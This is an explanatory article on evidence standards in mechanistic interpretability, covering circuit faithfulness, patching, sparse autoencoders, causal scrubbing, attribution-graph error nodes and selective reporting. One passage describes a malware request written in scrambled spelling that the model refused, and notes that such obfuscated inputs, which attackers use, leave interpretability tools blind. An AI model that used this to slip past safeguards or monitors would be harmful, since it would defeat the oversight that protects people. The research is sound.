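# Unexplained behaviours, negative controls and multiple comparisons in mechanistic interpretability

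## What a mechanistic claim says and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, but they don't write the procedure the network ends up following. The network may therefore translate or add correctly without its developers knowing how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the field's main approaches as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test those proposals.

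A mechanistic claim is a statement that named internal parts of a network produce a given behaviour in a given way. Such claims are hard to test because a network has many parts, and several of them can look responsible for the same behaviour. Three safeguards from experimental science apply: reporting the cases that an explanation does not cover, running the same method where there is nothing to find (a negative control), and adjusting for the number of parts searched (a correction for multiple comparisons).

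### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the network assigns to it as the next token. Activations are the numbers the network computes between the input and the logits. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed once training ends.

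At each token position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds a value to each number in it. After the last layer, the list at the last position determines the logits for the next token. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has twelve per layer, or 144 in all. At each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed mixture of what it reads there to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It passes the stream through simple units called neurons and adds the result back.

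A model can be drawn as a graph, with its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher says carries out one task.

### A circuit for finding the indirect object

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The researchers generated the test sentences by filling fifteen templates with random names, places and objects.

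The main score was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.56). The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and saying the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads implement roughly this procedure. They found these heads by working backwards from the logits, checking at each stage which earlier heads fed into the ones already found.

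| Class of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
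| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the copying when the name movers are out of action |

### Ablation and activation patching

Attention patterns alone could suggest a story like this one. To test it, researchers intervene on the network while it runs.

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. The crudest choice is zero, but later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They used mean ablation:

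1. Write sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"), so that no name is the right answer.
2. Run the model on them and average the head's output at each position, template by template.
3. Run the original sentence with that average in place of the head's real output.
4. Compare the logit difference with its value in the untouched model.

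The average still encodes that a name appears in a given position, but not which name it is or whether it appears twice.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. A small drop under ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component was not contributing beforehand.

Activation patching swaps in the component's output on a different, carefully chosen input. Take the example sentence as the clean input, and as the corrupted input the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, where the right answer is "John". Run both and save the activations. Then run the corrupted sentence again with one component's activation overwritten by its clean value. If F is the logit difference for "Mary" over "John", the patching score of component k, in the form that Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in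 *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give it, is

Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k's clean activation) − F(corrupted run).

A large score means that this component alone restored much of the clean behaviour. The swap can also go the other way, with a corrupted activation overwriting a clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Patching clean into corrupted (denoising) tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching corrupted into clean (noising) tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Corrupting one of two heads changes nothing if the other can produce the behaviour alone, and restoring only one changes nothing if the behaviour needs both.

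The choice of corrupted input also determines what the experiment tests, as the S-inhibition heads show. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four heads with outputs from altered sentences. Before the replacement, the logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.55. Outputs from sentences in which the two names had exchanged roles lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same places lowered it only to 2.45, while outputs from sentences that kept the repeated name but moved its first occurrence lowered it to −0.99. The heads evidently pass on more about the repeated name's position than about its identity, which a test with a single corrupted sentence would not have shown.

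Wang and colleagues used a narrower variant, path patching, for the backward search. In path patching, the swapped output reaches only chosen recipients, which separates a head's direct effect on the logits, for example, from its effects through other heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Single interventions do not show whether the 26 heads together explain the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for testing this. Here M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference when every attention head outside C is mean-ablated.

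A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Here the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit is said to achieve 87% of the model's performance. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a smaller version with 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers among others, had a gap of only 0.1.

A circuit C is complete if it still behaves like the model M when the same heads are removed from both. Formally, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. This criterion can detect redundancy that faithfulness misses. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, either one is faithful but incomplete, and removing the one already found from the model reveals the other. There are too many sets K to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst case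 found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit fails this hardest version of the test, and add that the sets with large gaps mix heads from several classes and are hard to interpret.

A circuit C is minimal if, for each head v, there is some set K of other heads such that removing v along with K changes the score F much more than removing K alone, so that |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, also removing head 8.10 (layer 8, head 10) lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing the weakest backup heads changed it by only 0.04, about 1% of the model's score, and whether that is large enough is a matter of judgement. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) later turned criteria of this kind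 into formal statistical tests.

### Probes, features and automatic labels

Other methods start from the content of the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from them. To test whether GPT-2 small encodes which name occurs twice, one would save the residual stream for many sentences, label each with the repeated name, train the probe on some and measure its accuracy on the rest. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe is trained separately from the network, so high accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

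A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that is trained without choosing a property to look for. It takes a list of activations h, computes a much longer list z = f(Wh + b), and reconstructs the original as ĥ = Vz + c. Training sets W, V, b and c, while f is a simple fixed function. Training penalises both the gap between h and ĥ and the amount of activity in z, so that only a few entries of z differ from zero at any token. Each entry of z is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, which neurons often lack. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used a public SAE that represents a list of 768 activations from GPT-2 small with 24,576 features.

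Nobody reads all 24,576 of the SAE's features by hand, so a language model looks at passages where a feature is active and writes a description. The auto-interpretability score measures how well that description predicts where the feature is active in other text. Feature 17,491, for example, has a label about cryptographic keys and a score of 96 out of 100. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such a score does not confirm that the feature has any causal role.

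### The null hypothesis and the p-value

All these methods return numbers, which need a baseline to be interpreted. Suppose a researcher ablates one head on ten IOI sentences and the logit difference falls on nine of them. The null hypothesis is the uninteresting explanation that the researcher tries to rule out, in this case that the head is irrelevant and ablating it is as likely to raise the logit difference as to lower it. The test statistic is the quantity computed from the data, here the number of falls. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Under this null hypothesis, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of rises and falls are equally likely. Ten of them contain exactly nine falls and one contains ten, so p = 11/1,024, or about 0.011. This is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the researcher rejects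 the null hypothesis.

The p-value applies only to the null hypothesis used to calculate it, and it is not the probability that the head is irrelevant. Ablating any head might disturb the model enough to lower the score. Nine drops out of ten would then be unsurprising, and the researcher would need a different null hypothesis, which can be difficult to choose.

### Four strengths of claim

Reports of interpretability work slide easily between statements of quite different strength. The name movers can illustrate four of them.

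The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that a probe can decode "Mary" from the residual stream. This is enough for some purposes, such as a monitor that flags certain content and only needs to decode it reliably.

A stronger claim is that the component affects the output, and testing it requires an intervention. A component can be strongly associated with an output without causing it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts and required the exact name as its next word, a harder test than comparing two names. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255 (p ≈ 10⁻³²). Feature 17,491, the one with the cryptographic label, was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. If the feature caused the failures by representing the wrong sense of "keys", removing it should have raised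 accuracy. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed it, accuracy on the keys prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature was not what held the model back, at least not by itself at that layer.

The next claim, that the component does this step, needs evidence of what the component computes as well as evidence that it matters. For the name mover heads, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal representation of a name, passed it through the part of the head that determines what the head writes, and checked whether the same name was among the top five logits. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is evidence that the heads copy names, which damaging them could not have shown.

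The strongest claim is that a circuit is the whole mechanism. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports evidence against this claim for the IOI circuit. A greedy search found sets of heads for which the circuit failed the completeness test, and the circuit analysis left the MLP layers intact. Ablating every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so these layers contribute something that the 26-head circuit does not describe.

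Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, similarly distinguishes between information that is present, attributed to a component, perturbable and causally used, none of which implies the next. Joshi and colleagues state the general rule in terms of causal inference. Evidence of association does not justify a claim about interventions, and the average effect of an intervention does not justify a claim about what would have happened on one particular input.

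A claim of the right strength can still mislead in three ways. First, its failures may go unreported. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, and they wrote that their analysis did not fully explain these cases. A reader who saw only the 87% would not know about them. Second, the claim may lack a control. A copying rate of 95% is impressive because the rate for an average head is below 20%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which probes, SAEs and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Third, the number of components tested may go unreported. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered and each was given the ten-sentence test above, one or two would probably show at least nine falls by chance, and a paper that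 described only those heads would report a p-value of about 0.01 for each.

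## Measuring what an explanation leaves out

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small reproduces 87% of the network's average logit difference. The missing 13% is only one kind of unexplained remainder, and researchers measure each kind differently.

**Failures within the task.** The circuit and the full network may disagree on some inputs that the explanation is meant to cover. A researcher finds these inputs by running both on every input in the task and recording each difference separately instead of pooling them.

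**Behaviour outside the studied inputs.** Wang and colleagues built their sentences from fifteen templates, so the 87% describes those templates and not indirect objects in general. To measure what the explanation misses elsewhere, researchers would have to draw inputs from a wider population and report the share on which it still holds. That share depends on the population, and nobody can list all the text a language model might receive.

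A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction never matches the original activations exactly. The size of the mismatch is easy to compute, but describing what the reconstruction misses is harder.

The IOI analysis left the MLP layers intact and did not explain what they do. Researchers can ablate such unexplained components together and measure how much the score changes, or estimate what share of the influence on the output passes through them.

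A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on another. An SAE could reproduce every activation perfectly and still have thousands of features whose purpose is unknown. A circuit in which every head has a well-tested role could still fail on a tenth of its inputs.

### Why an average hides failures

Faithfulness is usually measured as an average. Wang and colleagues' measure, |F(M) − F(C)|, is the absolute difference between the model's average score and the circuit's, so inputs on which the circuit scores higher than the model can cancel inputs on which it scores lower.

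Three hypothetical circuits for the same task are tested on 100 inputs, and each recovers 90% of the full network's logit difference on average. The full network's logit difference is the same on every input. Circuit A recovers 90% of it on every input. Circuit B recovers 100% on 90 inputs and 0% on the other ten. Circuit C recovers 140% on half the inputs and 40% on the other half.

| Summary of the 100 inputs | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
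|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recovery | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 25th percentile | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| 5th percentile | 90% | 0% | 40% |
| Lowest recovery | 90% | 0% | 40% |
| Mean absolute error (distance from 100%) | 10 points | 10 points | 50 points |
| Share of inputs with at least 80% recovery | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Share of inputs with at least 95% recovery | 0% | 90% | 50% |

The mean absolute error reveals circuit C's errors, because overshoots and undershoots no longer cancel. It can't separate A from B, because ten complete failures add up to the same total error as a hundred small shortfalls. The lowest recovery and the 5th percentile, the value that marks off the worst 5% of inputs, both separate them. At the 25th percentile, B looks like the best of the three, because B's failures make up only the lowest tenth of its inputs.

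The share of inputs above a threshold depends heavily on the threshold. Circuit A passes on every input at a threshold of 80% but on none at 95%. A one-sided threshold also counts inputs where circuit C recovers 140% as successes, although a circuit that overshoots by 40% is not behaving like the network. If the researcher accepts only recoveries between 80% and 120%, C fails on every input.

Overshooting like C's can easily happen in practice. For example, the IOI circuit without its negative name movers could produce a larger logit difference than the full network.

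None of these summaries shows which inputs an explanation fails on. If B's ten failures were all sentences with a particular word order, B would be an exact explanation of a known set of inputs, and arguably more useful than A. If the failures had nothing in common, a user could not tell in advance when to trust B.

### Searching for the worst inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the failures of three published circuits. One was the IOI circuit. Another, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit number greater than 11. The third, in a small four-layer transformer without MLPs, predicts which parameter the documentation of a Python function will describe next.

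They treated each circuit as a set of edges and tested it as follows:

1. Run the full network on a clean input x and save M(x), its probabilities for every possible next token.
2. Pick a corrupted input x′ from the same kind of task. Run the network on x again, but let every edge outside the circuit carry the value it would have on x′. This is resample ablation, and it gives the circuit's probabilities C(x, x′).
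3. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, the sum over all tokens t of M(t) × ln[M(t)/C(t)]. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows when the circuit gives little probability to tokens that the network considers likely.
4. Repeat for every pairing of 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones, rank the million results and inspect the worst.

For example, if the network put all its probability on "Mary", a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of e^−5.15, or about 0.6%.

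| KL divergence from the full network | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Maximum found | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

The worst cases had patterns. For IOI, they often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit may become active only in such contexts. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted input, which contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean input did not contain it. In both cases, the failing inputs are evidence that the circuit may be missing components, which an average would not have shown.

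The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely token matched the network's. One could also have predicted that these cases would be the worst, because they paired a clean input containing a very high number, such as 94, with a corrupted input ending in 01. The high number leaves few valid completions, while 01 allows almost any.

The 87% faithfulness figure for IOI is based on the logit difference between two names, while the mean KL divergence of 5.15 covers the whole vocabulary. A circuit could do well on the first measure and badly on the second by ranking "Mary" correctly above "John" while giving both too little probability. The KL test was also harsher than the original test because it allowed the corrupted sentence to mention a different object and place, and the choice of ablation can change a circuit's score. Comparing typical and worst inputs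 is more informative here than the absolute divergence, because the same ablation applies to both.

The evaluation is called adversarial, but it searched by random sampling, so the maximum is only the worst case found so far. If one input in a thousand triggers a failure, 1,000 random inputs will all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bringing that risk below 5% takes about 3,000 inputs.

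Percentiles are easier to pin down. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show how to use a slightly higher percentile of the sample as a safe upper bound on the true one. Suppose a researcher wants to bound the true 95th percentile with the sample's 96th. The bound fails only if too many of the sampled values happen to fall below the true percentile, and that number follows a binomial distribution. With n independent samples, a target percentile p and a margin ε,

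Pr(bound holds) = F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p),

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For p = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, 1,282 samples give 95% confidence. For the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence, the number rises to 31,236. The million pairs in their main experiment reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs, so they are not independent. Counted cautiously as 1,000 samples, they bound the 95th percentile with about 92% confidence.

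A sample of this type doesn't cover behaviour outside the population it was drawn from. The IOI dataset contained only eight possible objects, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso note that the circuit might perform very badly on others.

### Causal scrubbing and the loss it recovers

Ordinary ablation can test which components matter, but an explanation usually also specifies what information each one carries. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a test that covers both. If two activations mean the same thing according to the explanation, swapping them should not change the model's behaviour.

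The introductory example is a model that receives three numbers and returns true or false. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B does the same for the second, and D computes whether either check succeeded, while the third number and component C are irrelevant. If that is right, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 both exceed 3. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input.

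The algorithm works backwards from the output, making as many of these swaps at once as the hypothesis permits, and then measures the loss of the "scrubbed" network. Loss is the penalty that training minimises, and for a classifier it is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. A vague hypothesis permits few swaps and so passes this test easily, but researchers can make it more specific step by step and see when the loss starts to rise.

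Researchers then convert the scrubbed loss into a percentage:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

L_model is the loss of the untouched network. L_random is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs, so that each output is unrelated to the right answer. If L_model is 0.1, L_random is 2.1 and L_scrubbed is 0.7, the hypothesis recovers (2.1 − 0.7)/(2.1 − 0.1), or 70%.

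Despite its name, this percentage can exceed 100% or fall below 0%, so it is not a true share. If the scrubbed loss were 0.05, lower than the network's own, the result would be 102.5%. This can happen when the hypothesis omits a component that raises the loss on these inputs, because resampling its activations weakens that effect. If the scrubbed loss were 2.5, the result would be −20%, and the swaps would have produced confident wrong answers more often than shuffling does.

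The baseline also makes the hypothesis look better than it is. Confident wrong answers are heavily penalised, so shuffling a confident network's outputs gives a worse loss than assigning every answer equal probability. Always answering "50%" on a true-or-false task gives a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so the hypothesis that recovered 70% in the example, with a loss of 0.7, would do no better than that.

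Chan and colleagues tested causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Their final hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, but the scrubbed loss was 1.22. Since 26% of the test sequences balanced, a model that always gave that probability would have had a lower loss, 0.57. The hypothesis may still have captured something real, because a few overconfident errors can outweigh many correct answers. But a reader who saw only the 72% figure would probably imagine a much better match.

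Loss recovered has the same weakness as average faithfulness, because it compares two averages and errors on different inputs can cancel. Comparing the losses input by input would reveal these errors. Averages are still used for a reason, which is that some of a network's behaviour is effectively noise, and an explanation that had to match every output would have to explain the noise too.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect hypothesis can pass the test. One case relevant to sparse autoencoders is when researchers split an activation into a part their hypothesis describes and a residual they treat as unimportant. Scrubbing then swaps in residuals from other inputs, and the average loss may barely change even though the residual matters on a few inputs. Treating the residual as noise is safe only if it has no structure that the network uses.

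### What sparse autoencoders miss

For an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, the reconstruction error is the list of differences e = h − ĥ. To summarise it over many tokens, researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. An SAE that always returned the average would have an FVU of 1, and a perfect one would have an FVU of 0.

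Earlier work had found that the error falls as SAEs get wider, but towards a floor above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error using public SAEs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted simple linear predictors on 150,000 of them and tested the predictors on the rest.

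The activation h helped a great deal to predict the error, which it would not do if the error were patternless noise. A linear probe on h explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error from token to token, depending on the model, layer and SAE. Predicting the whole error vector, including its direction, was harder, but a linear map from h still explained between 15% and 72% of its variance. Engels and colleagues found that most of the effect was not due to the SAE reproducing every feature a little too weakly, which would also leave an error that resembles the activation.

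They also found that the tokens larger SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones smaller SAEs reconstruct poorly. An average FVU of, say, 20% can therefore hide that the missing content is concentrated in particular passages, just as an average faithfulness of 90% can.

The predictable part, or linear error, seems to contain features that the SAE has not learned yet, and it shrinks as SAEs grow. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across SAEs of very different widths with the same number of active features per token. If that trend continues, widening the SAE will never remove this error. A further experiment suggests that the two parts differ. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well and learned features that were harder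 to interpret.

When the language model ran on reconstructed activations instead of the real ones, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both worsened its predictions in proportion to their size. A more exhaustive search for the best combination of features barely reduced the nonlinear error, but using the SAE outputs of earlier layers reduced it more.

It is less clear how much damage the error does compared with other disturbances. Engels and colleagues report that Wes Gurnee had earlier found that substituting an SAE's reconstruction hurts a model more than a random change of the same size. Two later studies found no such difference when they compared the substitution with a change in the direction from one real activation to another. A random change moves the activation somewhere it would rarely go, and the network may be insensitive to such changes.

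### Error nodes in circuit tracing

Anthropic's work on circuit tracing explicitly marks what an explanation leaves out as a gap in the explanation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reproduces an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the MLP's output from a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers.

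Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" made of features that people can try to interpret. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

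Small errors at each layer add up. The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. But Ameisen and colleagues had excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, researchers artificially remove the gap between the outputs of the model with transcoders and those of the original model. They run the original model, subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from each real MLP output, and add the difference back in as an error node. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These steps guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features explain anything.

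The result is an attribution graph whose edges show how strongly each token, feature or error node contributes to the features after it and to the output. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones (they "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it), and nobody can interpret them.

The graph can be used to measure how much of the output depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to prompt tokens rather than error nodes. To calculate it, researchers scale the absolute strengths of the edges entering each node to add up to 1, then trace the influence backwards from the output until it reaches a token or an error node. Suppose the output receives 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from an error node, and that feature receives 80% from a token and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.7 ×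 0.8 = 0.56, even though neither step lost more than 30%. A more lenient completeness score gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly features or tokens. One example graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness.

Making a graph readable reduces this coverage. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the less influential nodes and count the pruned ones as error. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Their default setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and its completeness to 0.70, and a smaller graph with 27 nodes had a completeness of 0.58. The simplified diagrams in the published case studies leave out still more, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score those.

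Error nodes are more common on some prompts than on others. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the transcoder had probably been trained on little text like this. Someone trying to get around a model's safeguards would also use unusual inputs.

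A graph can have a high replacement score and still leave out a large part of the explanation, because the score does not count the fixed attention patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which was active on the correct answer. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. Ameisen and colleagues describe many cases in which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

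Some components appear in the graph but have no known role. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) often found late-layer features that become active just before a particular word and make that word less likely. One such feature made "Austin" less likely in a prompt where "Austin" was the right answer. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure what the features do or why they are so common.

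In a follow-up, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic and four other organisations reported that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on smaller open models. They also reported that they often could not trace the important circuits because error nodes were too common. In GPT-2, adding a direct linear connection to each layer's transcoder reduced its reconstruction error without improving the replacement score, so capturing more of each activation does not necessarily make more of the computation traceable.

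Lindsey and colleagues also estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that this share is hard to quantify precisely, and that even their published examples, which are successes, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is still valuable, because the case studies alone would suggest a much more reliable method. But they do not state how many prompts they tried, and they used neither a fixed criterion for satisfying insight nor a random sample, so the estimate is a poor guide to how the method would do on other prompts.

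A failure to find a mechanism is also ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model writes rhyming couplets, and in about half of the poems they found features for a planned rhyme word that were active before the line began. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned.

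## Why failures should be reported

The argument for reporting failures has four steps:

1. Readers take a mechanistic claim to cover a range of inputs, not only the examples in the paper.
2. Researchers usually choose those examples after seeing the results.
3. Examples chosen in this way do not reveal how often the explanation fails.
4. A paper should therefore give the failure rate on a stated set of inputs, along with a sample of the failures.

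### What a claim covers

Some claims need only one good example. Showing that a model planned a rhyme in one poem establishes that it can plan rhymes, and a hundred poems without planning would not refute that. But the claim that a neuron detects song titles describes what the neuron does in general, and readers will use it to predict the neuron's behaviour on untested inputs.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that such predictions can fail badly. They used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they found the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most and looked for something they had in common.

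Among questions from Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a simple explanation and seen no sign that anything was wrong with it.

Neuron 221 was not a special case. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences from these datasets without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators saw a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers. They both saw a pattern in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences.

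Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The Quora questions furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other. The annotators also contributed. One reported 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another reported 23 in 40.

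When the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

Testing more Quora questions would probably have supported the song interpretation again, so a low failure rate on a narrow set of inputs can support the wrong explanation.

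### What chosen examples can show

Readers cannot easily check how researchers chose their examples, because a paper may not mention the ones they passed over. Picking the clearest example is not necessarily dishonest, since it is often the best one for teaching. Doing so causes little harm if the paper also reports results across all inputs, as Wang and colleagues did when they averaged the logit difference over 100,000 sentences.

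If a paper leaves out failures, readers can learn almost nothing about the failure rate from its chosen examples. Suppose a researcher tries an explanation on 40 prompts and publishes six on which it works. If the explanation works on 90% of prompts in general, the researcher will almost certainly find at least six successes. If it works on only 25%, the probability of finding at least six is still 96%, so the six published successes barely help a reader tell these two cases apart.

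If the researcher had instead drawn six prompts at random and published all of them, six successes would have had a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%, in the first case and 0.25⁶, or 0.02%, in the second. They would then be about 2,200 times as likely under the better explanation.

A rate doesn't show which inputs fail, so a paper should also publish some of the failures. These should be a random sample too, because authors could otherwise choose the most forgivable ones.

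### Two explanations of the same network

A partial mechanism is still a finding, but the unexplained part can determine how to interpret the rest, as happened in a dispute about small networks trained on group operations.

A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must predict the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing both. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test every one.

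Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. According to this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and compares the product with every possible answer. The comparison score, a sum of diagonal entries called the character, is highest for the right answer.

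In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the characters of two group representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this approximation lowered the loss by 70%. In the main cluster of hidden neurons, about 12% of the variance fitted none of the predicted terms, but removing it did not hurt performance. They also examined networks trained on seven different groups and found signs of the same algorithm in all of them.

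The researchers expected networks to learn two of the representations equally often, because both use four-by-four matrices. They reported that, across 50 training runs, the networks learned one far more often than the other, even though the less common one should have performed better for the same total size of weights.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on rearrangements of five objects and 100 on rearrangements of six. Nearly every hidden neuron responded to cosets, which are sets of rearrangements such as all those that put object 1 in place 5. They proposed that each neuron helps determine whether the combined rearrangement belongs to one such set, and that the network uses many of these results to identify the answer.

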